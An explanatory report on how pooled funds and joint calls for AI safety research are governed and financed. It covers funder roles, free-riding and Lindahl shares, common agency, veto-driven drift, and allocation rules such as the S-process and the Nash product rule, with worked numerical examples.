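# Multi-funder coalitions and pooled funds for AI safety research

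## What a pooled research fund is and who does what in it

A pooled research fund is one budget that several organisations pay into and one team spends through a single selection process. In AI safety research, the contributors are usually some mix of philanthropies, AI companies and government bodies. The two best-known cases are the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, and the fund has since grown to £27 million.

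AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes as working out how to build AI that does what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee. Governments fund this work to protect public safety and security. Philanthropies look for problems that businesses neglect. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* asked in 2026 whether commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem an applicant proposed to study. Companies have mixed reasons. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justified a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project by arguing that outside teams can explore ideas that may not fit any single organisation's plans.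 The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* presented the fund as part of a pledge the Forum's members had made at the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models.

Philanthropists have pooled money for more than a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Education First's *Striving to Thriving* (2024) describes a continuum of collaboration in which funders first only learn together, then agree on grantees but invest separately, then combine their money, and finally create a new organisation. *Shifting Power*, a British study by Baumgartner and Sachrajda based on 15 interviews with funders, fund staff and grantees, defines a pooled fund as one where multiple funders contribute money and delegate the grantmaking to a separate entity. Under this definition, contributors give up the choice of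 grants.

### Who decides what

Five decisions shape any research programme: the agenda (which questions it funds), selection (which proposals win), contract terms, publication, and renewal. These decisions are split among seven roles, though one organisation often fills several of them.

| Role | What it does | Decision it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Puts in money, computing resources or staff time | Whether to join, on what conditions, and whether to pay again |
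| Host | Owns the programme and answers for its decisions | Final approval of grants, the main contract terms, the future of the programme |
| Administrator | Runs applications, contracts and payments | How the contract works in practice: checks, payment dates, reports |
| Programme manager | Turns the fund's purpose into a research agenda and a set of grants | The agenda, usually the shortlist, and advice on renewing a grant |
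| Advisory board | Brings in outside judgement | Often nothing formally; it influences the agenda |
| Reviewer | Scores proposals | Selection, up to the point of recommendation |
| Grantee | Does the research | Methods, and publication unless the contract restricts it |

Real funds do not divide roles as neatly as the table does. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2021), which hosts such funds, lists a neutral home, governance, grant management and subject expertise among the things an intermediary can provide, so one organisation can fill three or four of the table's rows. Roles also merge over time. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first administered the AI Safety Fund, but the Frontier Model Forum has managed it directly since June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

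Publication is the hardest decision to assign to one party. Researchers would normally expect to control it, but the UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions would depend on the type of project and the source of its funding. Two teams in the same programme could therefore, in principle, work under different rules. Renewal is decided for both the individual grant and the fund as a whole, so a programme manager may want to extend a successful grant but find that the contributors have not renewed the fund.

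### One million pounds, five ways

Suppose an AI company has £1 million to give, and a university team wants £500,000 to study whether AI models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The company's say over that team's work depends on the funding arrangement it chooses.

In a pooled fund, the company has most of its influence before it pays. It can bargain over the fund's purpose, ask for a seat on the advisory board, or decline to join. Its £1 million then mixes with the other funders' money. If the pool holds £10 million, the company has in effect paid a tenth of every grant, including £50,000 of the university team's £500,000, and can't claim any project as its own. The programme manager writes the agenda, reviewers score the proposal, the host approves it, and the administrator issues a contract with the host's rules on publication. The company next has real influence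 when the host asks for more money. European research agencies call this kind of pool a "real common pot", which ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds* contrasts with a "virtual common pot", where each agency pays its successful applicants directly.

In a virtual pot, which is one form of joint call, funders issue a shared invitation to apply, and each then pays for the projects it chooses. The company keeps its £1 million until it has picked a project. It shares control of the agenda, because all the funders must agree on the text of the call. But it decides alone whether to fund the university team's proposal and whether to pay for a second year, and it writes its own contract, including the publication clause. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind announced a call of this kind with four partners, worth up to $10 million. Researchers apply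 once, and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences runs the operations. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that whichever partner pays for a project may add its own conditions. Schmidt Sciences, for example, caps indirect costs at 10% and normally pays for large multi-year projects in one-year instalments, without guaranteeing the next.

In a virtual pot, each funder's money stays separate, which affects how teams choose partners. JPI Oceans' *Joint Calls*, written for applicants to European marine research programmes, notes that teams have to choose partners partly by which country's funder has money available, regardless of the partners' quality.

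A matching grant is a promise to give money if others do. The company might offer £1 for every £1 that other donors give, up to £1 million; if they raise only £600,000, it pays £600,000 and keeps the rest. It influences how the money is used by setting the ratio, the deadline and which donations count. If the company matches gifts to a fund, the fund's programme manager chooses the projects. If it matches gifts to individual projects, the other donors choose, and the university team gets nothing from the company until somebody else has backed it.

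An earmarked contribution goes into a shared budget with a restriction on how it can be spent. If the company gives its £1 million only for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works, it fixes part of the fund's agenda. The programme manager must spend that £1 million on interpretability even if reviewers rank other proposals higher, and none of it can go to the university team, whose project is about behaviour under test. The host still controls contract terms, publication and renewal unless the company has negotiated a say in those too. The narrower the earmark, the closer the contributor comes to making the selection itself, and an earmark for one named laboratory is much like a direct grant, but with more paperwork. Gifts in kind also restrict spending to some extent, since a team can't pay a postdoc in cloud-computing credits.

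Finally, some funds accept money from many donors but leave every decision to one grantmaker. These are still pooled funds because they have one budget and one selection process, but the donors do not govern them together. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *The Many Paths to Launching and Scaling a Collaborative Fund* describes a common origin, in which a single philanthropist or foundation has the idea and invites others to join. When one grantmaker decides everything, the company influences how its £1 million is spent only by choosing that grantmaker. If it later dislikes the university team's findings, it can stop giving.

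Funds of the same legal form also differ in what a donor gets for £1 million. Giving Compass, a guide for donors, cites Oceans 5, a marine conservation fund that gives each donor a voice in decisions and has two levels of engagement, including one for "partners" who donate $1 million. A fund's label for itself is also a poor guide to how it works. The Alignment Project is called a fund, but each funder in its coalition may score applications by its own criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. This makes it partly a joint call.

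### Additionality, fungibility, conflict of interest and drift

Additionality is the spending or research that happens because of a contribution and would not have happened without it. If the company joins a pool with £1 million but cancels £700,000 of grants it would otherwise have made to the same field, the additional spending is £300,000. Grantees worry about such cancellations. One told Baumgartner and Sachrajda of a fear that large funders would consider their part done once the pool had paid, and would stop giving directly. OpenAI explicitly claimed additionality for its grant to the Alignment Project, saying that the money increased the number of already-vetted projects the fund could support in that round. The claim does not address what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the $7.5 million.

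Fungibility is the extent to which money given for one purpose frees other money for different uses. If the programme manager had already planned to spend £3 million on interpretability, she can count the company's £1 million earmark towards that sum and move £1 million of unrestricted money to, say, mathematical theory. This breaks no terms, but interpretability gains nothing. If she had planned to spend nothing on interpretability, the earmark would give it an extra £1 million.

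A person has a conflict of interest when they have power over a decision and stand to gain or lose from it for reasons unrelated to its merits. An obvious example is a reviewer who works for a company and scores a university team's proposal to test that company's model. A donor's wealth can also create a conflict. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that some of the field's largest private donors have fortunes heavily exposed to AI. Chen worries about how much funding would survive a crash in AI companies' value, but the same holdings could also give a donor a financial stake in what safety research finds.

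Lowest-common-denominator drift happens when a shared programme moves towards work that no contributor objects to and away from the work that any of them thinks best. For example, the company might dislike the university team's study because it could make the company's latest model look bad, while a government contributor might dislike a rival proposal because it touches on a bill before parliament. A third proposal, for a shared glossary of testing terms, could then win the grant because neither objects to it, even though neither would have funded it alone.

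### The reasons people give for and against pooling

Most of the stated reasons come from philanthropy in general, often from people who run or advise such funds. Among these sources, *How Philanthropic Collaborations Succeed, and Why They Fail*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, has the most evidence. The study surveyed 95 funders and 330 grantees of ten collaborations and interviewed participants in 15 others that had faltered or failed. In the survey, 94% of the funders called their collaboration a success, but the researchers had picked those ten for their strength, so the figure is weak evidence about pools in general.

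Pooling lets several funders pay for a programme that matches the size of a problem, and each risks less if it fails. Funders in the survey cited this advantage of scale, but they more often mentioned learning and useful relationships in the field. Pooling also lets funders share expertise. Few foundations or ministries employ anyone who can judge a proposal on interpretability, and a pool lets them split the cost of someone who can. OpenAI gave a version of this reason when it pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's existing grantmaking process and its stock of proposals that experts had already reviewed.

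Pooled funds appeal to researchers because they can write one proposal instead of perhaps five, and may also have only one set of progress reports to write. Some grantees told Baumgartner and Sachrajda that a pooled fund's forms were simpler and its staff easier to be honest with. The survey in Stanford Social Innovation Review gives weaker support: 60% of grantees reported no costs beyond those of an ordinary grant from one funder, which doesn't show that they saved anything.

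A pooled fund is supposed to give both grantees and contributors credibility. A small research group can present a grant from a well-known pool to other funders as an endorsement. The contributor gains some distance from the decisions. Most such collaborations have their own staff and boards, as Devex's *What are philanthropy collaboratives and why do megadonors like them* explains, so no individual donor is solely responsible for how the money is spent. An AI developer that wants outsiders to believe tests of its own products may value this distance more than the money it contributes.

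One argument against pooled funds is that they delay grants. Contributors must agree on a purpose, a legal structure and a budget before anyone can apply, and each brings its own restrictions and reporting requirements. Losing months matters in AI safety research because the systems under study change so quickly. One person who works in such a collaboration told Baumgartner and Sachrajda that a badly run pool can be "a really admin-intensive way of doing something you want to do anyway". The administration also costs money that could have gone to researchers.

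Another complaint is that pooled funds require compromise. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, participants in the 15 collaborations that faltered or failed most often blamed a lack of strategic clarity, including mismatched goals. Many boards also dislike giving up control. Bridgespan's *Collaboratives as a Philanthropic Asset Class*, which is favorable to the model, starts with the question of why more money does not flow through collaborative funds.

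Contributors' distance from grant decisions is useful to them, but it makes it harder for everyone else to tell who is responsible. If a pool turns down a good proposal or funds a bad one, the contributors can blame the host, the host can blame the reviewers, and the reviewers can blame criteria that somebody else wrote. Baumgartner and Sachrajda add that a fund inside an existing funder may adopt its host's habits until the two are hard to tell apart.

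Grantees also worry about funding becoming concentrated. One told researchers writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review that when one funder walked away, there used to be two or three others to try, and that the idea of all the big funders in a field sitting around the same table was frightening. A pool also lasts only as long as its contributors stay interested. Its staff have to keep raising money while they give it away, and if they can't count on next year's contributions, they may offer researchers only short grants.

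## Economic theory: what to expect when several funders share a programme

A public good is something that everyone can use at once and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Published safety research is close to a public good. A method for catching a deceptive AI model helps every developer and government, whoever paid for it, so each funder has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Most of the theory relevant to pooled funds starts from this incentive.

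### Free-riding

Suppose a philanthropy, a government agency and an AI company all care about one research programme. Each has a budget w, gives g to the programme and keeps w − g for other purposes. The three gifts add up to total spending of G. Each funder values the programme at a ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much that funder cares. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns: every doubling of the programme is worth the same amount, so the tenth million matters less than the first. A funder's payoff is

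w − g + a ln G

Let a be 6 for the philanthropy, 4 for the agency and 2 for the company, with money in £ million.

An extra pound brings a funder research it values at a/G pounds, so it keeps giving only while the total, G, is below its own a. That limit is £6 million for the philanthropy, £4 million for the agency and £2 million for the company. If they give separately, the philanthropy provides the full £6 million and the others give nothing, because at that total another pound is worth only 67p to the agency and 33p to the company.

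An extra pound is worth (6 + 4 + 2)/G, or 12/G, to the three funders together, so they would jointly want to spend £12 million, twice what is spent under free-riding.

Cost-sharing can support the larger figure. A funder that pays a share s of every pound wants spending to rise until a/G = s. Setting G at 12 gives shares of one half, one third and one sixth. At those shares, all three funders would want a £12 million programme, and they would pay £6 million, £4 million and £2 million. Economists call these fractions Lindahl shares, after Erik Lindahl. A matching grant can put them into practice. If the agency and the company together add £1 to every £1 from the philanthropy, the philanthropy gives £6 million and the total reaches £12 million. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) describe a similar general result, in which two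 contributors reach the Lindahl outcome by subsidising each other's gifts.

But the agency and the company would be worse off. They were already getting £6 million of research without paying for it. Doubling it is worth 4 ln 2, about £2.8 million, to the agency, which has to pay £4 million. The company pays £2 million for a gain of about £1.4 million. Only the philanthropy gains overall, since it pays the same £6 million as before for twice the research. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) found that, among countries sharing a public good, Lindahl shares leave everyone better off if incomes are not too unequal or if there are many countries. In the example, the agency and the company lose because the funders value the research so unequally. Three funders with an a of 4 each would spend £4 million in all if they gave separately, and all of them would gain by splitting £12 million equally.

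The three unequal funders all do better than under separate giving if they split the cost differently, with the philanthropy paying £9 million, the agency £2 million and the company £1 million. But under this split they disagree about the total. The philanthropy, which pays three quarters of every pound, would prefer £8 million, while the other two would prefer £24 million. So the contract has to fix the total. It also has to make each gift conditional on the others, because the agency does better by staying out if it expects the other two to go ahead without it at £8 million, the total that suits them jointly.

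All of this assumes that the funders know one another's values of a, which nobody can look up. Under Lindahl shares, a philanthropy whose a is 6 but who claims it is 3 pays £3 million towards a £9 million programme, and ends up about £1.3 million better off than if it had been honest.

Free-riding also distorts what the money is spent on. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) shows that voluntary giving typically produces the wrong mix of public goods as well as too little of them. If only the philanthropy cares about mathematical theory, with an a of 6, while all three funders care about shared testing tools, with an a of 4 each, then acting alone they spend a total of £6 million on theory and £4 million on tools. Acting together, they would spend the same on theory but £12 million on tools. Separate funders favour their own priorities and neglect work that is moderately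 useful to everybody. There is therefore a theoretical case that pooling improves how the money is divided, regardless of how much it raises.

### Neutrality and crowding out

Additionality depends on how far contributors cut back when others give. In the simplest models they cut back a great deal.

Suppose two funders each give until the money they have left equals the programme's total, G. (A funder does this if its payoff is the logarithm of what it keeps plus the logarithm of G.) If each starts with £6 million, each gives £2 million and keeps £4 million, and the programme gets £4 million. If £1 million moves from one funder to the other before they give, the richer funder gives £3 million and the poorer gives £1 million. Each still keeps £4 million, and the programme still gets £4 million.

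Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that redistributing income among givers does not change the total supply of a single public good, G, even if their preferences differ greatly. When every giver has chosen its best gift, the amount it keeps for itself depends only on prices and G. Adding up all the budgets gives an equation that contains total income but not its distribution, so G does not depend on who holds the income. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, reached the same conclusion in a more general model, for small redistributions among people who already contribute. In a pooled fund, this means that a philanthropy that quietly gives another contributor the money for its contribution changes only the list of names.

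The result holds only if everyone affected is already giving and, as Warr notes, nobody loses more than they were giving. If £3 million moves between the two funders instead of £1 million, the poorer one is left with £3 million and stops giving. The richer one gives £4.5 million, and the total goes up.

Crowding out follows from the same logic. If a government taxes contributors to pay for the public good, they reduce their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax, as Faias and colleagues explain. Money from a new funder may be only partly offset. In the two-funder example, £1 million from outside raises the programme's total by a third of a million pounds, because the existing funders put part of what they save back into the programme. In the example with the philanthropy, agency and company, the offset is complete, because the philanthropy responds to an outside donor's £2 million by cutting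 its own gift from £6 million to £4 million. The fund's accounts would show a new £2 million contribution, although total funding for the programme would not have changed.

Earmarks can fail in a similar way, even across several fields. Faias and colleagues give an example, from later work by Cornes and Itaya, that can be adapted to AI safety. Funders 1 and 2 pay for safety testing, and funders 2 and 3 pay for interpretability. Someone moves money from funder 1 to funder 3, hoping to shift research towards interpretability. Funder 1 then cuts its spending on testing. Funder 2 makes up the gap with money it would have spent on interpretability, and funder 3 replaces that money with its new income. Total spending on each field is unchanged. One funder that is active in both fields and cares only about the totals is enough to undo the shift.

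Economists have found these predictions hard to believe. Andreoni points out that the basic model predicts almost nobody will give in a large economy, whereas many people give to National Public Radio and the American Red Cross. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, modifies the model by assuming that people also benefit from the act of giving itself, whether through relief from guilt or social pressure or simply a "warm glow", which makes someone else's donation a poor substitute for their own.

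If the philanthropy's a of 6 is split into 5 for the programme and 1 for its own gift, its payoff becomes w − g + 5 ln G + ln g. On its own it still gives £6 million. When an outside donor puts in £2 million, the philanthropy gives about £4.45 million, rather than the £4 million it would have given without the split. The total rises to about £6.45 million, an increase of less than a quarter of the outside donor's gift. How closely real budgets follow this model is an empirical question. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem in the laboratory and found that group totals fitted the prediction, even though individuals adjusted their gifts too little.

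For an AI company, the warm glow from giving might be credibility with regulators or a place on the list of contributors. The company can't get these benefits from a rival's gift, so it is less likely to cut its own contribution when others give. But a company that gives for these reasons also has less reason to care how the fund spends the money.

### One manager, several paymasters

So far the programme has had no manager. A different problem appears when it has one whose effort the contributors can't observe directly. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) model several "principals" (here, the contributors) who each try to influence one "agent" (the programme manager). Each principal separately offers rewards that depend on results, and the agent decides what to do based on all the offers together. For a programme manager, the rewards are probably more often renewed funding,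 good references and an easier life than bonuses.

In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the funders' combined incentive package is always the cheapest way to bring about the action the agent takes, but that action may be the wrong one. Under fairly natural conditions, the agent works less hard than the funders would jointly like, because each of J funders weighs 1/J of the gain from extra effort against the full extra cost of encouraging it. Suppose a stronger reward would cost £60,000 and produce research worth £120,000, with the benefit shared equally among three funders. Each would weigh a £40,000 benefit against the £60,000 cost and decline to offer the reward, although a single funder who received the whole benefit would offer it.

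When funders decide collectively, Bernheim and Whinston treat them as a single principal, just as shareholders who disagree can still settle on one pay package for their managers. A pool with one board, one contract and one renewal date therefore avoids the problem of having several principals. The problem returns when contributors call the manager separately, attach their own earmarks or renew on different dates. The paper proposes an intermediary that takes the principals' money and is the only party to deal with the agent. A host could do this if it is willing to bear some risk and the contributors stay away from the manager. Side deals among contributors don't solve the problem if they can still reach the manager themselves.

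Conflicting aims weaken the incentives further. Carrasco (2010), in *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, summarises a 1996 model by the economist Avinash Dixit, in which principals who make separate offers give the agent weaker incentives than they would if they acted together. In a research fund, the company might praise the manager for interpretability grants and complain about every testing grant, while the agency does the reverse. Even if both push hard, their responses largely cancel out, so she gains almost nothing from working on either.

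Weak rewards aren't obviously bad for research. Strong rewards for measurable results might push a manager towards quick papers, while weak ones leave her freer to use her own judgement. Weak rewards also make the choice of manager more important. Bernheim and Whinston find that having separate principals does no extra harm if the agent's preferred action is also the one the principals jointly want. Funders who find such a manager hardly need to give her incentives.

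*Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman) shows that principals acting separately can still bring about an efficient action if information is complete and each one's offers truthfully reflect what it values. But *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) finds that lobby groups on the same side free-ride on one another when they have to motivate a policy-maker and can't make her pay them. The second model looks closer to a research fund, because contributors can't usually fine a programme manager. It also suggests that choosing like-minded contributors won't fully solve the problems of having several funders.

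Some of the literature supports keeping funders apart. Carrasco cites a model in which two strongly biased principals do better than one because their biases offset each other. In Carrasco's own model, a firm invests more in its skills when it answers to two regulators than when it answers to one, because the regulators compete for its attention and leave it more of the gains. The analogy with grants is loose, but a university laboratory deciding whether to build an expensive speciality may have similar reasons to prefer two funders to one pool.

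### Vetoes

In the models above, contributors influence a programme by paying, but they can also do so by vetoing proposals. Suppose the philanthropy, the agency and the company each give each of four proposals a score out of ten, and any score below 4 vetoes that proposal.

| Proposal | Philanthropy | Agency | Company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: tests whether the company's models behave differently when watched | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.67 |
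| Q: studies a safety rule that is before parliament | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6.67 |
| R: builds engineering tools that industry might pay for anyway | 2 | 9 | 9 | 6.67 |
| S: writes a shared glossary | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

P, Q and R each have one opponent, so only S remains, even though it has the lowest average of the four. This lowest-common-denominator drift occurs without anyone behaving unreasonably.

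Every other common rule does better here, though none of them settles the matter neatly:

- Under majority vote, P, Q and R each beat S by two to one. Against each other they tie.
- Choosing the highest average also leaves a three-way tie. It gives funders a reason to exaggerate too, since the company can sink P by scoring it 0. Formal allocation procedures try to limit such games.
- A manager who is free to choose can break the tie on grounds the scores leave out, such as which team is strongest. The result is then as good as her judgement.
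- If the funders take turns and there is money for three grants, they will often pick P, R and Q. But the order matters. If the philanthropy opens with Q and the agency takes R, the company is left with P and S, and it picks the glossary.

Over several rounds, each funder does better if nobody has a veto, though it might still want one because without it, it will sometimes have to pay for a project it scores at 2. If the pool funds P, Q and R in successive years, each funder collects 9 + 9 + 2 = 20 points, compared with 15 from three years of projects like S. All three would gain by giving up the veto together, as long as each trusts the others not to bring it back when it is their turn to fund a project they score at 2.

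The calculation changes if a project can do real damage. The company might score P below zero, for example, because the study would publish a working method for breaking into its systems. If that score is below −3, P's average falls under 5 and the glossary is the better choice. A veto therefore makes sense for serious harms, but using it to express mild dislike can lead the funders to reject a better project.

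The drift toward bland proposals gets worse with more contributors. Suppose each contributor independently has a 30% chance of vetoing a bold proposal and a 5% chance of vetoing a bland one. With three contributors, 34% of bold proposals and 86% of bland ones get through. With ten, only 3% of bold proposals do, compared with 60% of bland ones. If the contributors are all alike, their objections overlap and they block fewer proposals, but the ones they block are consistently of the same kind. A pool made up only of AI companies, for example, might approve most proposals but never fund a study that embarrasses AI companies.

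A funder can have a veto in practice even if the rules don't grant one. Bernheim and Whinston assume that any principal can stop the agent from taking part by making a bad enough offer. A contributor that supplies a third of the budget and might leave if P is funded has much the same power, and a manager who knows this may never put P on the shortlist.

### When pooling should help direction, and when it should harm it

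Funders can compromise without drifting, as a fifth proposal shows. Let T be a set of shared testing tools that all three funders score at 7. It is nobody's first choice, but its average of 7 is the highest on the list. Majority vote would reject it in favour of P, Q or R. The veto rule, which did badly before, would leave only T and S, and T would win. Whether a cautious pool funds good work therefore depends partly on whether there are good projects that all the funders support. A list of unobjectionable grants is also weak evidence of drift unless one knows what the pool turned down.

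Theory predicts that pooling improves the direction of research most when the neglected work, like T, is valuable to every contributor but not valuable enough for any one of them to pay for alone. The gain is more likely to last if the contributors commit several years of money at once, choose a manager whose goals already roughly match their shared goals, and do not interfere with the manager's decisions. A right to object should cover named harms, not matters of taste.

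The prediction reverses when the best projects look like P, Q and R, which some contributors strongly support and another strongly dislikes. Separate funders would pay for those projects without asking permission. A pool will tend not to fund them if each contributor can block a grant or credibly threaten to leave over one, and adding contributors makes this problem worse.

These remedies conflict. To stop free-riding, each contributor should make its gift depend on the others' gifts. But if those conditions continue after the fund has started, any contributor can collapse the fund by withdrawing, which gives it an informal veto over every grant. Contributors can avoid this by applying the conditions only at the start, so that nobody pays until everyone has signed and nobody can take the money back after that.

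## Formal rules for dividing a shared budget

Contributors who have committed their money still have to divide it. A formal rule lets them do this without giving anyone a veto or leaving every choice to one manager. People state their opinions as numbers and a formula turns these into grants, so they don't have to agree. One such rule, the S-process, already directs tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it to AI safety. Two others come from economics and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions.

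### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants meant to help humanity and other sentient life survive and flourish in the long term. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The clearest description of its S-process, where the "S" stands for simulation, is in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023).

Advisers called recommenders read the applications and draw a curve for each applicant, showing how much value each further dollar would have. The curve normally slopes down, because an applicant's first $100,000 tends to do more good than its fifth. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much it values letting that person direct each further dollar. An algorithm then distributes the budget in small steps. At each step, it picks the recommender the funder most wants to direct the next dollars and gives them to the applicant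 that recommender now values funding most. The recommenders discuss the results and their disagreements, and revise their curves until they finalize them at a last meeting.

Suppose a funder has $500,000 and two recommenders, Asha and Ben. The funder rates the first three $100,000 steps through Asha at 10, 8 and 5, and the first three through Ben at 9, 6 and 3. The five highest ratings give the order Asha, Ben, Asha, Ben, Asha. Asha and Ben value the three applicants as follows.

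| Applicant | Asha's value for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 | Ben's value for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 10, 9, 7 | 6, 5, 3 |
| Training course | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 4, 2 |
| Theory group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 2 |

The algorithm always looks at the next $100,000 an applicant would receive, whoever directed the earlier money to it.

| Step | Recommender | Laboratory | Course | Theory | Recipient |
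|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asha | 10 | 8 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 2 | Ben | 5 | 8 | 9 | Theory |
| 3 | Asha | 9 | 8 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 4 | Ben | 3 | 8 | 7 | Course |
| 5 | Asha | 7 | 6 | 0 | Laboratory |

The laboratory ends up with $300,000, and the course and the theory group with $100,000 each. Asha thinks the theory group is worthless, but she can't stop Ben from funding it. If the funder had averaged the two recommenders' numbers, the laboratory would have received $300,000, the course $200,000 and the theory group nothing.

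Ben can't increase his influence by exaggerating all his numbers. Multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the result, because the algorithm compares them only with one another. Directing more money to the theory group also leaves him less to direct elsewhere.

But Ben can gain by hiding what he likes. Suppose he guesses that Asha will pay for the course if he doesn't, and he reports its value as zero. At step 4 his money goes to the theory group, and at step 5 Asha funds the course, which she now values more than a third payment to the laboratory. The theory group gets $200,000 and the course still gets $100,000. The grants are now worth 35 instead of 31 by Ben's true values, but 27 instead of 34 by Asha's. So the S-process does reward some strategic reporting. The discussions partly deter this, since Ben may have to explain his zero to Asha, and a funder who catches him can trust him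 less in the next round.

The 2025 round was far larger than this example. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders directed $34.33 million of Tallinn's money, more than the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected to recommend. Six worked in a main track, three in a "Freedom" track concerned with concentrations of power, and three in a "Fairness" track concerned with people whom AI might leave behind.

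The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and the 2025 grants fit that aim. The three recommenders in the Freedom track accounted for all of the $200,000 recommended for AI Safety Camp, a training programme. They also accounted for $1.561 million of the $1.607 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. The figures combine the recommenders in each track, so a grant may have had two or three advocates instead of one, but most of the twelve recommenders gave little or no support to either organisation.

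The Freedom track directed $13.99 million and the Fairness track $1.8 million, although each had three recommenders. The fund had expected both to direct between $2 million and $4 million. Because the funder's curves set how much money each recommender directs, a diverse panel doesn't guarantee a diverse set of grants.

Projects that many people like moderately can also lose out to projects that one person loves. This could happen to the shared testing tools that all three funders scored at 7 in the earlier example on vetoes. The fund partly addresses this problem with a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. It directed $3.58 million in 2025, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research organisation FAR AI.

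The algorithm gives recommenders no way to mark a grant as harmful. Asha's zero for the theory group has the same effect whether she thinks the work is useless or dangerous. In 2025 at least two recommenders publicly disowned the $667,000 recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio, but it stayed on the list. Only the funder can stop such a grant, by making final adjustments after the algorithm has run.

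Applicants have strategic choices too. In 2025 they could agree to take some of their money as a matching pledge. The algorithm raised the evaluations of those who agreed, to reflect the outside money their grants might attract. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the recommendations.

The S-process has pooled judgement more than money, which makes it closer to a joint call than to a pooled fund. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025. The round in the second half of 2023 had two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The fund's announcement lists their grants separately, with about $1.5 million from the institute going to four organisations. Funders can also ignore the recommendations. Before that round ended, Tallinn gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which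 the process later recommended $223,000.

The process also makes crowding out unusually easy to see. Just before the 2023 round finished, a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, decided on $9.62 million of grants, with Tallinn again the largest funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund entered those amounts into its own algorithm so that applicants to both programmes would not receive too much. A Lightspeed grant could therefore reduce what an applicant received from the Fund.

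Outside donors can use the same curves to see where more money would go and to find work that the original budget left underfunded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results of rerunning the simulation with either $5 million or $15 million added. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received another $220,000 in the first case and $1.21 million in the second.

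### The Nash product rule

The S-process works best when one funder wants advice from several people. The Nash product rule is for several contributors who have each set money aside and disagree about how to spend it. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) argues for this rule.

Each contributor i puts in an amount Cᵢ and states uᵢ(x), the value it places on each pound spent on project x. If the fund spends δ(x) on each project, contributor i's total value is

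uᵢ(δ) = the sum over all projects of uᵢ(x) × δ(x)

The rule chooses the division δ that makes the following product as large as possible:

u₁(δ)^C₁ × u₂(δ)^C₂ × … × uₙ(δ)^Cₙ

A product falls to zero if any of its factors is zero, so for every contributor who values at least one project, the rule funds something that contributor values. Contributors who put in more money have larger exponents and therefore more weight.

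In the simplest version, contributors list the projects they approve of. Each uᵢ(x) is then 1 if contributor i approves of project x and 0 otherwise, and a contributor's total value is the amount of money going to projects on its list. Suppose a philanthropy puts in £6 million and approves of mathematical theory and testing tools, while a company puts in £2 million and approves of theory and interpretability. Theory is the only project on both lists, so it gets all £8 million.

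Now a government agency joins with £4 million, and approves of testing tools and a study of safety regulation. If £x million goes to theory and the rest of the £12 million goes to tools, the philanthropy approves of everything, the company approves of x and the agency approves of 12 − x. The product is

12⁶ × x² × (12 − x)⁴

The product is largest when x is 4, so theory gets £4 million and tools get £8 million. Spending anything on interpretability or regulation would make the product smaller.

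The agency paid £4 million and got £8 million of work it approves of. Brandl and colleagues prove that when a contributor adds money, spending on the projects it approves of rises by at least that amount. A contributor therefore does at least as well by joining as by spending the same money on those projects alone, as long as the others follow the rule whether or not it joins.

They also prove that it is always possible to divide the spending so that each contributor pays only for projects it approves of. In the example, the agency's £4 million goes to testing tools, the company's £2 million goes to theory, and the philanthropy puts £4 million into tools and £2 million into theory. The company can't veto the tools, but it doesn't have to pay for them. The funders don't need a common account, because the rule could assign each funder projects to pay for directly. This would suit a ministry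 that can't legally hand its budget to somebody else.

These guarantees protect the contributor that joins, but existing contributors may lose. Before the agency joined, £8 million went to theory, and afterwards only £4 million did. That is still twice what the company paid, but the company would have had a good reason to keep the agency out.

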